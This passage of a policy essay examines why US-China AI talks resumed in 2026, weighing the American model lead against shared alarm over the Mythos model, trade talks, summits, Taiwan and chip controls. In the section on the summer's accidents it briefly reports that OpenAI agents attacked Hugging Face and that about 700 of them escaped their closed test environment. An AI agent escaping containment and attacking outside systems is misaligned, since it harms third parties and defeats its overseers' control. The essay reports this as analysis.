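Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and "didn't seem particularly interested in it". He may be unfair to them, since they replaced him. But Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race, a view that would make a lead a reason to move faster.

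The order of events doesn't fit Bessent's explanation. Sullivan gave his advice during the transition, before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that shook American confidence, the same day. So the new team was already uninterested when the US lead still looked comfortable.

Poor relations were probably a less important reason for the gap than the new administration's lack of interest. The trade war may have contributed, since tariffs of over 100% left little goodwill for anything else, but it also led Bessent and He to hold at least five rounds of trade consultations in 2025. They did not hold an AI dialogue in that channel, although they later used it for AI.

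The following winter is the most useful part of the record. Relations were calmer after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, and in November 2025 Trump accepted an invitation to a summit in Beijing. American models were still months ahead on hard tests. In January 2026, Sullivan publicly argued for sustained, senior-level talks on AI risks. Even so, there is no sign that the governments moved towards official AI talks before April.

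### Mythos and the return to talks

Officials told the Los Angeles Times in the week of the Beijing summit that alarm in both capitals over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. This is the most direct evidence for shared danger as the cause, because the officials gave this explanation at the time, before they had an agreement to defend. Sullivan said that the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks", and one senior official said that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to "open up a conversation". So Mythos seems to have given the two governments a subject to discuss, and the summit seems to have set the timing.

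Bessent himself seems to have been frightened. The newspaper describes him as "spooked" after he met the heads of America's largest banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses. He then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. The scare reached Washington partly through the banks, which may also be why the Treasury ended up leading the talks. A few days after the article appeared, Bessent told CNBC that the American lead made the talks possible. Both explanations could be true if danger made him want to talk and the lead made him feel safe doing so, but then the lead would have removed an obstacle to talks rather than given him a reason for them.

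The lead probably mattered more in Beijing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Some heads of Chinese AI companies had said earlier that they might never catch up. Sullivan thinks China has felt more urgency since 2024. If its officials became keener to talk because an American model was so far ahead, Bessent is right about part of their motive.

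One reason for caution is that Beijing has an incentive to sound weak. The Los Angeles Times notes that in past negotiations, such as those to join the World Trade Organization, China pleaded that it was behind and won easier terms. Another is that some of the change in Chinese thinking had little to do with Mythos. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. David Edelman, the former White House adviser, told the Brookings podcast that he now hears Chinese counterparts worry that the technology is moving faster than their government can. Such concerns could have grown even while China was catching up.

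The two governments' "shared alarm" also had different causes. Beijing fears American hacking tools more as the US lead grows. Washington feared criminals and expected Chinese models to reach the same level, which Singer wrote would probably happen soon. That gives Washington a reason to talk because its lead won't last, which is almost the opposite of what Bessent said.

The months after May are a weak test of Bessent's explanation. On CAISI's measurements, the gap shrank by about two months between April and June. If Bessent were right, this should have made talks harder, but the governments reached their agreement in September. However, the change was small, the two measurements came from tests of different Chinese companies' models, and the two leaders had already committed to a dialogue.

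### The Chinese ship and the summer's accidents

On 18 September 2026, two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that American forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report prepared with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the story, the report circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

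*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), a summary by the news agency AFP, reports that officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN had four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The US command for the region didn't immediately respond to AFP. AFP and Huxiu both retell CNN's story, so they don't confirm it independently.

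On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). The opening summary of Huxiu's article calls the mistake over the ship a direct cause of the agreement, but the writer later acknowledges that neither government has linked the two and invites readers to compare the dates.

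CNN's story can't have started the talks, because Reuters had reported in July that they would probably take place in September. A Jewish World Review column repeated that expectation eight days before CNN's report. The idea of an emergency channel predates the Reuters report.

The officials who explained the revival in May cited Mythos rather than the near-boarding. The near-boarding could still have played a part, because it happened in the spring and some American officials knew about it long before the public did. But Beijing may not have known about the ship. When reporters asked after CNN's story, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter, according to Huxiu. If that was true, the incident could not have alarmed both governments until two days before the talks.

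An AI incident channel might not have helped with the ship either. The Americans didn't know they had an AI incident until they found the mistake, and by then they no longer had any reason to board. An ordinary question to Beijing about the cargo would have been more useful.

The summer's accidents also came too late to have restarted the talks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue. According to Huxiu, about 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 escaped their closed test environment. The attack may have helped turn a loose plan for a channel into a written agreement, since each government would want to hear about such an event from the other, but no official has said so.

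The number of AI incidents does not reliably predict when governments talk. Huxiu cites Stanford's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before, yet the two governments held no AI talks that year. They changed their minds because one model frightened bankers and security officials.

### Summits, the trade truce and Taiwan

American and Chinese presidents met in person six times between November 2023 and November 2026. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, all but the October 2025 meeting in South Korea produced something on AI. The Geneva talks, the only session not attached to a summit or a round of trade talks, produced no agreement.

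This pattern makes summits look more productive than they are, because governments save announcements for them. Diplomats had been working on the nuclear promise long before Lima. But a summit also creates a deadline. Hass, who helped run an earlier visit by Xi to the United States, told the Brookings podcast in July that the two leaders knew in May they would meet again in September. By announcing an AI dialogue, they created an expectation of progress in between. With Miami, Trump and Xi would have four meetings in eight months, and each one gives officials a reason to find something their leaders can announce.

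Trade set much of the calendar as well. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November and topped the agenda in New York, above AI and critical minerals, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent and He would have had to meet that month even without concerns about AI. Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", according to Mueller (2026) in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*. The foreign ministries would normally handle a hotline, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said only that the idea was still at the concept stage, according to Huxiu.

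The economic channel explains how AI got onto the agenda so quickly in 2026. But the same two men were already negotiating in 2025, when AI wasn't on the agenda, so something else must have led to the decision to raise it, and Mythos is the best candidate.

Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted other talks between the two countries. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited the island in August 2022, China cut off communication on subjects from military affairs to climate, according to USIP's *Sullivan's Beijing Mission*. In May 2024, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected overall relations to affect later AI talks too.

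China seems to have treated the AI talks differently from its nuclear consultations with Washington that summer. In July, it broke off the nuclear consultations because of Taiwan. In August, Wang told Sullivan to stop arming Taiwan and suppressing Chinese technology, and said it was wrong to deal with other countries from a position of strength. Yet at the same meeting, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the readout, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks. Taiwan doesn't seem to have caused the 2025 gap in the talks either, though a new crisis over Taiwan could still end them.

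### Whether chips were on the agenda

Several reports say that Washington kept its chip controls out of the September talks, based on comments by Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who took part in the New York meeting. The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 25 September that conversations about the best American chips were "not really happening in these negotiations". He called those chips the "crown jewels" of American technology and said they kept the country ahead.

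Greer was talking about the small number of high-quality chips that need a licence, and "not really" is not a flat denial. Huxiu reports a broader version of his statement that also covers chipmaking machines, but adds that a subject kept off the agenda may still have been discussed. American officials had been inconsistent about this before. According to Fudan University, one American account after the May summit was that the issue "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Looser controls were also reportedly among Xi's main requests for his September visit. Most likely, China raised the subject at some level and Washington refused to bargain over its best chips.

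If so, China accepted an AI dialogue without getting what it had asked for in Geneva, and less than three weeks after the American accusations of distillation. This counts against the idea that Beijing comes to AI talks mainly to obtain technology. But China could wait, because its companies could already apply to buy the H200 and He could raise chips again at the next round of trade talks.

Keeping export controls separate from the talks on AI risk may have helped both sides. In Geneva, the argument about export controls dominated a meeting on risk. In New York, officials could leave that argument aside and agree on a channel, although the better preparation that Hass had called for may have mattered as much.

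### Telling the lead from the alarm

A scare caused by a Chinese model would help show whether Washington's willingness to talk depends more on the American lead or on shared danger, which is unclear from the Mythos case. The scare would increase the danger but not the lead. US officials should become warier if the lead matters more, and the talks should speed up if shared danger does. If scaling01's forecast is right, this may happen around March 2027.

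The political explanation may be tested earlier, when the trade truce runs out on 10 January. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the truce. Greer says the two countries have agreed to keep some goods, such as farm products and medical devices, out of any future trade dispute, but neither government has announced similar protection for the AI dialogue. If the truce lapsed and the dialogue stopped while the American lead in models stayed the same, the lead could hardly be the reason.
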